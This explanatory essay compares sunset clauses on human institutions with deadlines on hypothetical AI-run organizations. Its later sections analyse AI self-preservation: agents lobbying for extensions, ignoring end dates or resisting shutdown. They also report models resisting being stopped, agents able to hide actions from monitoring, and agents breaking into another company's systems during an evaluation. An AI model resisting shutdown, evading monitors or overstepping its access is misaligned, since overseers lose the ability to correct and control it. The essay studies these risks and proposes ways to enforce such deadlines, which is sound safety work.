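The Resolution Trust Corporation had a job that was meant to end. Congress created it in August 1989, after hundreds of savings and loan associations had failed. Its job was to close or sell the failed ones and dispose of their assets, which included mortgages, junk bonds, hotels, houses and land. Its end date was December 31, 1996.

Critics accused the corporation first of working too slowly and then of dumping property at low prices. It turned to bulk sales and to partnerships in which private investors managed the sales and shared the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's *The Resolution Trust Corporation* (2008) reports that the corporation closed 747 institutions and recovered more than 85 percent of the value of the assets it sold. Estimates of the whole rescue's cost vary widely, but a common one is about $150 billion,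 mostly paid by taxpayers.

In December 1993 Congress moved the corporation's end date a year earlier, to December 31, 1995. The same law let the corporation continue to fund its work and required a task force to plan the transfer of the remaining work to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the permanent agency that insures bank deposits.

The two agencies had started preparing their staff almost two years earlier. Under an agreement from early 1992, they hired nearly all new employees on temporary contracts and made many promotions temporary too. By April 1995 the corporation had about 5,200 employees, down from a peak of 8,500, and three-quarters of them were on temporary appointments, according to testimony by the FDIC (1995). About 1,300 permanent employees had a right to jobs at the FDIC, and about 260 temporary employees would move there until their contracts ran out.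 Most of the rest had known since they were hired that their jobs would end.

This probably weakened the usual pressure to extend, because a temporary employee at a closing agency loses the chance of another contract, while a permanent one may lose a career. But temporary staff also take their knowledge with them when they leave, and GAO had warned that the cleanup would depend partly on how well the FDIC used the corporation's skilled staff. The task force tried to limit the loss of knowledge by reviewing 76 "best practices" and 63 computer systems that the FDIC might want to keep.

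The corporation also expected to leave about 700 active contracts, worth roughly $700 million, and 1,400 finished contracts that still needed final accounts. Contractors keep their rights when an agency closes. According to an FDIC (1995) press release issued two days before the closure, the FDIC would become the legal successor to these contracts on their existing terms. It would also run the corporation's affordable housing programme under the old rules.

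As GAO's *Cleanup of the Thrift Industry* had predicted, the work was unfinished on the closing date. According to Lawson's *Resolution Trust Corporation* (2020), the corporation handed the FDIC $7.7 billion in unsold assets, less than 2 percent of the $455 billion held by the institutions it had taken over. Many of these assets were among the hardest to sell, such as polluted land. In June 1995 the FDIC had also expected to inherit about 300 failed institutions, each of which it would have to wind up separately.

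Congress could close the corporation on time because it let the FDIC finish a small part of the work. An agency that had to sell its last polluted lot before closing might have lasted for decades, as the UN's residual mechanism for war crimes trials still may. Texas gives an abolished agency up to a year after its end date to settle its affairs, but the corporation settled most of its affairs before its end date.

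### Charters that kings and legislatures had to renew

Governments used end dates long before modern agencies existed. On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company and gave it a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade with Asia. James I made the charter indefinite in 1609, before that term ended, but kept the power to cancel it on three years' notice.

In the eighteenth century, Parliament put time limits on the East India Company's privileges and charged for extending them. The company paid £200,000 for an extension in 1730 and lent the government another £1 million at 3 percent for an extension in 1744. If a government can sell extensions, it benefits from setting a deadline but has little reason to enforce it.

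Later renewals removed the company's powers one at a time. In 1813 Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India, except for tea. In 1833 it told the company to stop trading, but let it govern India for another twenty years. The renewal of 1853 had no end date. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the government of India, but the company continued until 1874, mainly to pay its shareholders a dividend that Parliament had guaranteed. By then it had existed for 273 years, though it was originally chartered for fifteen.

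The First Bank of the United States had a much firmer deadline. Congress chartered it in 1791 for twenty years. It held the government's deposits, made loans, and restrained state banks by demanding that they redeem their notes in gold or silver. The state banks disliked this and wanted the government's deposits for themselves. Other opponents thought the bank unconstitutional, or objected that foreigners owned most of its shares.

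In January 1811 the House voted 65 to 64 to shelve a bill renewing the charter of the First Bank of the United States. In February the Senate tied, 17 to 17, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie by voting against renewal. The bank stopped its normal business in March, when the charter expired. Unlike DOGE, which had largely dispersed before its end date, the bank still had staff and customers, and its managers intended to keep it running.

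This is the best evidence here that a date alone can close a healthy organization. But the bank might have been renewed if a single vote had changed in each chamber. Closing it also didn't settle the matter. The banker Stephen Girard bought its building and opened a private bank there in 1812. The government had trouble financing its war with Britain, and in 1816 Congress chartered a Second Bank, also for twenty years.

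The Second Bank's federal charter expired in 1836, after Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal. By then the bank had obtained a charter from Pennsylvania, and it continued as a state bank until it failed in 1841. The federal deadline ended its role as the government's bank but not the organization, because another government was willing to charter it.

### Ten-year funds and two-year companies

Private investment funds are a better comparison, because thousands of them have similar end dates. A private equity fund collects money from pension funds and other investors, buys companies, and tries to sell them at a profit. It usually has a term of ten years, with perhaps two one-year extensions if the investors agree.

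Many private equity funds outlast their planned terms. Palico, an online marketplace for private equity investors, calculated in the mid-2010s that the median fund then winding up was about 13 years old. That figure leaves out funds still operating, so it can't show how long a new fund will last.

An investor who wants the fund to end on time has little leverage. The fund may own companies that nobody will buy at a good price that year, and a forced sale would hurt everyone. The manager often keeps earning fees in the meantime, though usually lower ones. Increasingly, managers sell a company to a "continuation fund" that they also run, and let each investor choose between cash and a stake in the new fund. The old fund can then close roughly on time while the manager keeps control of the company. Whether this counts as evasion depends mostly on whether investors got a fair price and a real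 choice.

Blank-cheque companies (SPACs) have a stricter arrangement. A SPAC raises money from the public before it has any business and puts the money in a trust account. It then usually has two years to merge with a private company, and must return the money if it fails. Shareholders can vote to extend the deadline, but anyone who wants to leave can withdraw their share of the trust when that vote is held.

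Pershing Square Tontine Holdings, the largest SPAC ever, raised $4 billion in July 2020 and returned it two years later because it hadn't completed a suitable deal. About 140 SPACs liquidated in 2022 and nearly 200 in 2023, after 613 had gone public in the United States in 2021. A new tax on share redemptions, due to take effect in January 2023, caused some of the rush to liquidate at the end of 2022.

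| | Private equity fund | SPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Usual term | 10 years | About 2 years |
| What it holds near the end | Companies that may be hard to sell | Cash and safe government debt |
| Who can extend | A majority or committee of investors | Shareholders, by vote |
| What a dissenter can do | Sell the stake, often at a discount | Take the money out |
| Common result | Extra years | Merger, extension or liquidation |

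The people who run a SPAC have at least as much reason to avoid shutting it down as a private equity manager has to keep a fund open. If the SPAC liquidates, they lose the money they put in and the large block of cheap shares they would have received in a merger. As time runs out, they may accept a bad merger rather than none. The deadline still holds fairly often because dividing up cash costs almost nothing and a majority of investors can't force the minority to stay invested.

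Shareholders' right to leave doesn't always make a deadline hold. Digital World Acquisition Corp. went public in September 2021 and agreed to merge with Donald Trump's media company. Its shareholders voted twice to extend the deadline for the merger. Few of them withdrew their money, because the shares were trading for far more than the cash they would have received. The merger went through in March 2024, about eighteen months after the first deadline.

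### Foundations that spend everything

A charitable foundation can also end by deliberately spending all its money. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, required his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years early, after helping to build thousands of schools for Black children in the South. Chuck Feeney's Atlantic Philanthropies gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020, as its board had planned since 2002.

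The Gates Foundation announced in 2025 that it would close at the end of 2045. It had previously planned to close twenty years after Bill Gates's death. Gates was 69 at the time of the announcement, so the new date is probably earlier than the old plan would have set. We can't yet know whether the foundation will meet it.

Closing on time is unusually simple for such foundations because the founder or a small board decides, no legislature has to act, and there is very little to renew once the money is spent. But in a 2009 Foundation Center survey of American family foundations, only 12 percent planned to limit their lifespan, while 63 percent meant to last forever and the rest hadn't decided. Writers on the subject also tend to choose foundations that kept their promise, and one that quietly dropped its plan to spend out would be much harder to find.

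### Do these features cause closure?

Several features recur in the successful closures, but each also appears in at least one body that stayed open past its date or got more time.

| Feature | A closure that had it | A counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| The main powers end before the body does | Civil Aeronautics Board | The East India Company lost its trade in 1833 but lasted until 1874 |
| The task can be finished | Resolution Trust Corporation | UNHCR's founders gave it three years to help the refugees of one war |
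| Staff expect to leave | Resolution Trust Corporation | UNIFIL's soldiers have always rotated home, but the force has lasted 48 years |
| A successor is ready | European Coal and Steel Community | The Rwanda tribunal's successor began work in 2012, but the tribunal closed in 2015, five years late |
| Renewal needs a vote that can fail | First Bank of the United States | Britain's Parliament approved every renewal of its temporary terrorism law |
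| The money runs out or goes back to its owners | Pershing Square Tontine Holdings | Digital World's shareholders mostly left their money in |

None of these features is enough to make a deadline hold, and most aren't necessary. The First Bank closed on time with only one of them. It kept its full powers until the last day, its work had no natural end, and no successor was ready to replace it. It closed because renewal needed a vote and its supporters narrowly lost.

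The features may also be signs that the people in charge had already decided to close the body. Congress removed the Civil Aeronautics Board's powers because it had turned against airline regulation, and it might have closed the Board for the same reason without a timetable. The Resolution Trust Corporation hired temporary staff because its managers expected it to end. A legislature that copied these arrangements for a body it wanted to keep could still vote to extend it.

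We can't distinguish between these explanations by studying only successful cases. If eight out of ten agencies that closed on time had a named successor, but so did eight out of ten that overstayed, the successor would have made no difference. Nobody seems to have measured how common any of the features in the table is among agencies that overstayed.

Naming a successor in advance probably makes a closure less harmful, whether or not it makes the closure more likely. Passengers kept their protections in 1985 because Congress had assigned them to a successor, and contractors knew in 1995 who would pay them. Having a successor may also indirectly help a deadline hold, since legislators have less reason to fear a closure that won't cause disruption. But it can also make it easier to close a useful body for bad reasons.

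The case for an exit right like the one in a SPAC is somewhat stronger, because it rests on hundreds of companies that had nearly the same clause at the same time, rather than on a few famous closures. Anyone can count how many merged, extended or returned the money. But a SPAC holds little except its investors' cash. A licensing board or a peacekeeping force has nothing comparable to return, and the people who depend on it can't withdraw their share and leave.

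## Would an AI-run organization try to outlast its deadline?

Some features that helped human-run bodies close on time, such as temporary contracts, worked by influencing the motives of the people in them. AI agents may not share those motives, but an organization of them could still try to outlast its deadline, even if no agent in it wanted power or cared about survival. The risk depends heavily on how the founders word the organization's objective. Most of the support for this is theoretical, because nobody seems to have published a test in which an organization of AI agents reached an end date.

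### Pressing for an extension without seeking power

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An organization that continues can achieve more of almost any goal than one that closes.
2. Agents that each pursue their own task will favour steps that keep the organization going, because their tasks depend on it.
3. The organization as a whole may therefore press for an extension, even though no agent in it seeks power.

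Suppose a state sets up a temporary AI-run office to digitize old court records. The agent that buys computing services signs a three-year lease because it costs less per month. The agent that plans the work books deliveries for after the office's end date, since there will still be boxes to scan. A third agent tells the legislature how many boxes remain and recommends another year. Each step is easy to defend, but together they make the office more expensive to close and give legislators a reason to renew it.

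The second premise is weaker than it looks. An agent that checks a single invoice can finish its task today and gains nothing from the office existing next year. The pressure to outlast the deadline would come mainly from agents with long tasks, such as planning or managing the backlog, and from any agent the founders told to serve the organization's overall objective.

### No pension to lose

Human staff resist closure partly because they would lose salaries, careers and colleagues. AI agents have no salaries or careers to protect, so any pressure to continue would come from the work itself. The closest human parallel is loyalty to a cause, like that of the March of Dimes volunteers who thought it wasteful to disband after the polio vaccine.

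A principal can't reassure an AI agent by offering it a transfer to another department, but it can rewrite the agent's task, which is easier than changing a person's ambitions. AI agents also won't leave for other jobs as the deadline approaches, as DOGE's staff did, so an AI-run organization could still be at full capacity on its last day.

Language models may not differ completely from people in this respect, because they learn from human writing. Thornley (2024) notes in *The shutdown problem* that they sometimes express a desire to avoid shutdown, on the grounds that it would stop them from achieving their goals.

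### Three ways to word the objective

Suppose the court records office digitizes 100 boxes a month and has a two-year mandate that ends on December 31, 2030. It can close on that date. It can spend two months' work on lobbying for an even chance of a one-year extension. Or it can spend one month's work preparing to carry on without permission, in which case it runs for another year before anyone stops it. The table gives the average number of boxes that would count towards each version of its objective.

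| Digitize as many boxes as possible... | Close on the date | Seek an extension | Ignore the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| by December 31, 2030 | 2,400 | 2,200 | 2,300 |
| until the mandate ends | 2,400 | 2,800 | 2,300 |
| with no time limit | 2,400 | 2,800 | 3,500 |

If the office's objective includes a fixed calendar date, the office gains nothing from an extension, because boxes digitized in 2031 don't count. If the objective runs until the mandate ends, the office gains by moving the date but not by ignoring it. If the objective has no time limit, ignoring the date is the best option, but only if enforcement is slow. If the principal could stop the office within a month, the extra boxes would at most make up for the month spent preparing.

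An instruction to digitize as many boxes as possible "before the deadline" could mean either of the first two objectives. A founder might not notice the ambiguity, but one reading gives the office a reason to lobby.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" is a common summary of why even an AI with a simple goal might protect itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that survival would help such an AI only until it had fetched the coffee. Similarly, survival would help an AI whose objective has a fixed end date only until that date.

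### Problems that a fixed date doesn't solve

Even an office with a fixed date in its objective has reasons to gather resources before then, since more money and scanners would let it digitize more boxes by December 31. It has no reason to care what happens afterwards. Suppose it needs computing services for its final year, and can pay $10,000 a month with no commitment or $6,000 a month on a three-year lease. The lease saves $48,000 before the end date, which the office can spend on digitizing more boxes, but it leaves the state owing $144,000 for two years of services the office won't use. Because commitments like this make closing more expensive, they could lead to an extension the office never sought.

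The office would also have a reason to resist closing early. If the legislature closed it after 18 months, the office would lose 600 boxes that count toward its objective. A fixed date in the objective removes only the reason to stay open after that date.

### The shutdown problem

Research on early shutdown began with a simpler case, a single AI agent with an off button. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for an objective that would make an agent shut down when someone pressed the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted any agents it built to shut down when the button was pressed.

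They started by scoring the agent on its normal work if nobody presses the button, and on shutting down if somebody does. If the shutdown score is too low, the agent gains by protecting itself from the button. If it is too high, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends deliberately giving an AI the goal of being shut down, and argues that the danger of it manipulating people into shutting it down isn't so serious.

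Soares and colleagues then examined a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the score so that the agent expects the same total either way:

- If nobody presses the button, the score is W, for normal work.
- If somebody presses it, the score is S + f, where S is the score for shutting down.
- f = (expected W if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses)

The adjustment *f* credits the agent for the work it would have done, so it has no reason to spend effort making a press more or less likely. But this creates a new problem, which Soares and colleagues consider harder to fix. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery respond to the off button would take a little time away from the agent's normal work. If the machinery doesn't respond, the agent will score badly on shutdown, but *f* rises to make up the loss.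 The agent therefore won't take even a minute from its normal work to make the machinery respond.

An AI-run organization might accept its own closure but make no effort to ensure that its contractors and any agents it creates stop too. *Human Control* (2023) therefore counts a system as shut down only when its subagents have also shut down.

The method also rewards an agent for arranging its own shutdown after bad luck. In one example, the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. Suppose it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score for normal work becomes 10, and the adjustment gives the agent 10 after tails as well. An organization that received full credit for the work it would have done could similarly seek closure whenever its results looked poor.

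Soares and colleagues also ask what shutting down means for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the structure might keep parts of the agent running for days. Organizations run by people handle this with a wind-down period, but someone still has to decide which work counts as settling affairs.

Thornley, a philosopher, shows that the difficulty extends beyond agents that maximize a score. He proves three theorems about agents that meet some fairly mild conditions, such as having consistent preferences. Roughly, they show that:

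- agents that prefer the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and agents that prefer a press will try to cause one;
- agents that discriminate between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences;
- patient agents will pay a cost now to control whether someone presses the button later.

His main difficulty is the trade-off between patience and control. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. That takes very little patience, but the agent would also give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. An impatient agent would give up less to avoid shutdown, but it would also be worse at any job that takes years to produce results, which includes much of what public bodies do.

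Thornley also considers training agents to dislike interfering with the button, but an agent could interfere in many ways, including misleading arguments, promises, threats and decoy buttons. Developers might train it to avoid only the methods they thought of, rather than interference in general. The theorems don't prove that the problem is insoluble, because they might not apply to an agent that breaks one of their conditions, such as one with no preference between a shorter and a longer life. But Thornley found no condition that an agent could break to clearly solve the problem.

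A sunset clause is easier to handle than an off button in one respect, because founders know the end date in advance, unlike the moment someone will press a button, and can write it into the objective. However, an agent that knows the date also has years to prepare for it.

Even an agent that shares its principal's goals may not always defer. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI assistant knows which computers some code will work on, while the user knows which computer they have. Both want the same result, but they do best if the assistant runs some code without asking. An AI-run organization would probably know far more about its work than the legislators who set its deadline, and might sincerely conclude that the deadline was a mistake.

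### Do most goals really favour survival?

The claim that almost any goal benefits from continuing is a version of instrumental convergence. This thesis, best known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue survival, resources and a few other useful things. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* challenges it by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires. In any one-off choice between two actions, those desires are as likely to favour one as the other, so some possible agents want to stay on and others want to be off.

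Gallow does find three weaker tendencies in an agent with random desires. It is somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, to keep its current desires, and to make choices that lead to more choices later. But the last tendency can lead it to take a dangerous option over a safe one. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Most of its possible plans begin with roulette, so it will probably play.

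Gallow also points out that something can be useful without being worth the effort. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few try to earn it, because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad likewise separates the claim that something would be useful from the claim that agents will pursue it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) partly defends the thesis. An agent that survives can usually produce the same outcome as its own destruction by doing nothing. Survival keeps that option and adds others, so an agent with random goals is more likely to choose survival than destruction if the two take equal effort. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney shows that without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which option gives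 it more power. He expects the thesis to predict behaviour better for agents that could gain nearly absolute power, which a court records office could not. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow that even on his analysis, agents are biased towards preserving their desires and keeping later choices open, though it concedes that the size of such biases is an open question.

Gallow's objection is strong against the claim that almost any AI would try to survive. It matters less for an AI-run organization, because nobody would choose the organization's goals at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for power-seeking needs more specific assumptions about an agent's design and motives, and a charter can supply such a motive. For example, an office told to digitize as many boxes as possible, with no time limit, would digitize more by staying open.

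The tendency to keep current desires may matter more in practice. If a legislature tried to add a fixed date to an open-ended objective, the office would expect to digitize fewer boxes and so would have a reason to resist the change. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute this step, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

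### What happens when agents work in teams

*ShutdownMod* (2026) cites work by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reporting that, in tests in 2025 and 2026, some leading AI models resisted being stopped before finishing a task. That evidence about single models doesn't settle how an organization of them would behave. Every agent might stop when told to, while the organization replaced each one and carried on. Or one agent might resist and the others overrule it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related objection, that the theory tends to imagine an intelligent agent with one overriding goal.

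The most direct study of AI organizations tested ethics rather than deadlines. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents in different roles on the same 12 tasks. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy gave business advice in situations based on real enforcement actions by American regulators. In the other two, an AI software team worked on a news recommendation system and a policy for treating hospital patients. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models that the study mainly focused on.

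With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business goals, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.48 lower on ethics, measured by how well they followed Anthropic's published principles. Single agents refused more tasks, but about 78 percent of the ethics gap remained after Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters, who didn't rely on the AI grader, also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

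Splitting up the work seems to have caused much of the problem. Manager agents gave other agents narrow tasks, and ethical limits that weren't written into those tasks tended to disappear. When some agents raised concerns by email, others ignored those agents and then left them off later messages.

An end date could disappear in the same way. A purchasing agent given a budget but no closing date may compare leases as though the office were permanent. The organization could then run past its deadline through neglect, even if its objective gave it no reason to continue. This is an inference from how the teams handled ethics, and it needs its own test.

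With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost vanished in the consultancy and hospital tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. OpenAI's models showed a difference in only some scenarios. All five models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions that no study of this kind has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Some of the teams' failures could therefore come from flaws their members already had.

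*Artificial Organisations* (2026) is more hopeful about teams, arguing that unreliable agents can be reliable together if the system itself controls what each one sees, so that agents who check the work have different information from those who produce it. Restricted information caused trouble for Shen and colleagues' teams, but the restrictions affected the agents doing the work. A checking agent that knew the end date and saw every contract might catch a lease that ran past that date. It would also need the power to block the lease, since Shen and colleagues found that adding reviews alone didn't close the ethics gap.

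## Could a deadline on an AI-run organization be enforced any better?

Parts of a deadline could be enforced better. A principal could cut off an AI-run organization's access and money on a set date more reliably than it can stop a human agency, because access and funding can expire without anyone acting. But the organization's leases and contracts would be about as hard to end as anyone else's, and its work would be much easier to restart elsewhere. People could also renew the organization, which is how most human-run bodies outlast their deadlines.

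### A shop in San Francisco

The best documented AI-run business is probably Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and games. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, signed a three-year lease for the shop (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). It then gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hours, and hired the staff.

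People still make more of the decisions than this suggests. Andon Labs handles permits and formally employs the workers. In August 2026 the lab announced Luna's first firing, of an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after the lab told it to look up the policy and assess the worker. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness*, Luna had also offered a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.

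An agent that loses track of its own attendance policy could also lose track of its closing date. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded the lab, said AI agents often fail to act without a direct prompt (The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Closing a business takes many steps that nobody prompts, such as giving notice to a landlord, so the founders shouldn't rely on the agent to take them.

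This is only one experiment, and the lab benefits from the publicity, although the logs it published aren't very flattering to Luna. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Andon Labs has run a similar test in Stockholm, in which another agent managed a café.

AI laboratories use far more agents. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000, according to Fortune (2026). But people still direct the work, so these laboratories aren't AI-run organizations in the sense used here.

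### Credentials that expire

The day after a human agency's mandate ends, its staff can usually still get into the building and log in. An AI agent needs digital credentials for almost everything it does, from opening a file to paying a supplier. The owner of a computer system can issue credentials that expire after an hour or a month, and the agent then loses access unless someone issues new ones. The expiry works like a small sunset clause and doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

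But enforcement does depend on who issues the new credentials. The non-profit Let's Encrypt provides security certificates for websites that last at most 90 days, and site owners usually have software that renews them automatically. This is sensible for a website, but it would make an AI-run organization's credentials permanent in practice. Federal agencies at least have to write a letter to renew an advisory committee. A better design would let software renew the credentials up to the end date and let only the principal move that date.

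Expiring credentials can also disable something that is still needed. In 2017 the credit bureau Equifax failed to notice a huge data breach for more than two months, partly because a certificate on its monitoring equipment had expired. An organization that is winding down still needs some access to pay its bills and hand over records, so its access should be reduced on the end date rather than cut off entirely.

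A principal can do this only on systems it controls. For everyone else, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in their 2024 paper *IDs for AI Systems* giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that anyone dealing with it could use to look up information about it. *Visibility into AI Agents*, which Chan wrote with another group of colleagues the same year, combined identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs.

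A register of agents could easily include end dates, though neither proposal is mainly about deadlines. A bank could then refuse payments from an agent whose mandate had expired. A landlord who wants the rent has less reason to check the register, unless the law makes contracts signed after the end date unenforceable.

### Budgets that run out

Agents can't work without computing power, and suppliers charge for it by use. A principal can therefore pay in advance and let the balance run out. Human staff have sometimes kept working without pay, as some American federal employees do during a government shutdown, but an agent stops when its supplier cuts off its computing power.

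But a prepaid balance doesn't set a fixed end date. A leftover $10,000 would last about 17 days at $600 a day, while an agent that costs $20 a day could run on it for 500 days. The balance needs its own expiry date, like the one that froze the Technology Modernization Fund in 2025.

A business can also earn money, so a prepaid budget by itself closes only the organizations that lose money, whatever their end dates. After four months Andon Market was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. If that came out of the original $100,000 and the losses continued at the same rate, the account would be empty in about ten more weeks. It would probably last longer, since the early losses must include some one-time opening costs. But Andon Labs plans to run the experiment for the full three years, so it would presumably add money if the account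 ran out.

### Agents are easy to dismiss and easy to rehire

Closing an AI-run organization should cost less than closing a human one of the same size, because AI agents have no jobs to lose. In the renewal model, that lower cost makes another short extension less tempting. This is probably the best reason to expect such deadlines to hold, though it applies less to organizations with human employees, such as Andon Market, which has three.

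The same feature makes a closure less final. Rebuilding the Civil Aeronautics Board would have taken years once its last employees had dispersed, but someone with saved copies of an AI-run organization's files and instructions might restart it in an afternoon.

Replacing every agent wouldn't end the organization either. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind Luna, while Business Today reports that Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal. One of them may be mistaken, or Andon Labs may have changed the model and the shop carried on as before.

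Having an AI run an organization makes little difference to its property obligations. Rent on the shop is $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over three years, nearly three times the money Luna received. If Andon Labs cut off Luna's credentials and closed the shop after one year, it could still owe up to $180,000 in rent, unless the landlord released it or found another tenant.

### A company with no members

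Someone also has to sign the papers to close an organization, and company law usually provides a person to do it. A Delaware corporation must have at least one human director. Its charter can set an end date, after which the company continues to exist for three years to settle its affairs but cannot carry on its business. This is stricter than the Texas rule for abolished agencies, which normally keep their full powers during their last year.

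The limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in a 2015 article, *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, that an LLC could be left with no human members at all:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a piece of software decides.
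3. The person resigns, and the company continues without members.

Under a model law that some American states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, doubt that courts would accept this reading, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

An end date in such a company's operating agreement might hold unusually well on paper, because no owner could vote to extend it. But if the software ignored the date, there would also be no owner to stop it or sell the company's property. A creditor or state official would probably have to ask a court to appoint someone to do so. A founder could avoid the problem by naming a responsible person in the charter and requiring the organization to close if the post stays vacant for, say, thirty days.

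### The same work under another name

A human agency's successor needs staff, files and months of preparation, but an AI-run office could transfer its files and working instructions in a day. That would make an orderly handover easier, but it wouldn't settle the kind of dispute over duties that delayed the Civil Aeronautics Board's handover.

Because AI agents are easy to copy, a deadline on them is also easy to evade. Suppose a state closes an AI-run office on December 31, and on January 1 the company that supplied the agents offers the courts the same service under a private contract. The Second Bank of the United States survived its federal deadline in a similar way, with a charter from Pennsylvania. This may be reasonable if the courts choose the new contract openly and pay for it from their own budget, but the deadline has failed if the contract continues the old mandate without a new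 decision by the legislature. A register would help more here if it listed the people responsible for each agent, because a reopened office could use new software under the same people.

The courts might also want the service very much by then. The median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026 but every day by mid-August. Researchers at an AI company are unusually eager to use such tools, but if people elsewhere adapted half as fast, they could come to depend on an AI-run office around the time of its first deadline.

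### A twelve-month mandate

In a hypothetical example, a state sets up an AI-run office to digitize court records during 2030. The state pays $100,000 a month and holds back another $150,000 for the wind-down. The courts administrator, a state official, is responsible for the office.

| Date | Step | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Create the office, set its end date and name the state archives as successor | Legislature | The office never opens |
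| First of each month | Issue one-month credentials and release $100,000 | Courts administrator and treasurer | The office stops within about a month |
| At any time | Approve contracts that run past December 31 | Treasurer | The office can't sign them |
| September 1 | Check a sample of the scans and publish a review | State auditor | Legislators see only the office's own figures |
| By December 1 | Vote on renewal | Legislature | The mandate ends on its date |
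| December | Copy the scans and collect the unscanned boxes | State archives | The boxes stay in a building that the state still rents |
| December 31 | Issue limited credentials for the wind-down | Courts administrator | Everything stops, including payments to suppliers |
| By March 31, 2031 | Pay the last bills, end the lease and return the unspent reserve | Courts administrator | The state still owes the rent |

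In five of the eight rows, the office stops or can do less if nobody acts. This improves on many human deadlines, such as those on American spending authorizations, because about a month of neglect would shut the office down.

But someone still has to collect the boxes and end the lease. Automatic expiry also makes it more likely that a useful office closes because an official was on holiday or the legislature ran out of time. The designers could reduce that risk with warnings and a deputy who can act, though each addition also makes it easier to keep the office open.

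The monthly approval is the step most likely to weaken. After approving the same credentials and payment four or five times, a busy administrator might well automate the approval. The office would then lose its monthly check, but the December 31 limit would still hold as long as the administrator couldn't change it.

Nothing in the table stops the legislature from renewing. In November the judges who use the scans may ask for another year, and legislators could grant it by changing one date in the law. The credentials, payments and contract limits would then work as designed until the end of 2031.

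### Who writes the evidence?

An AI-run organization could give its reviewers much better records than any human agency has. Its operators can log every message, payment and file the agents handle, and an auditor could search all of it. By contrast, Texas reviewers begin with an agency's evaluation of itself.

The records might still have gaps. Earlier in 2026, the AI safety research organizations METR and Redwood Research did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

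Even complete records may be too long for a person to read, so reviewers would probably use AI to summarize them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI systems might also come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and says reviewers should then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. A court records office is much less worrying than a powerful research model, but it could still overstate its results. An auditor could check the office's count independently by opening fifty boxes and comparing the papers with the scans.

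### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

AI developers have recently had to stop some of their own agents and training runs, which is the closest thing so far to a test of enforcement. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might be dangerously good at hacking.

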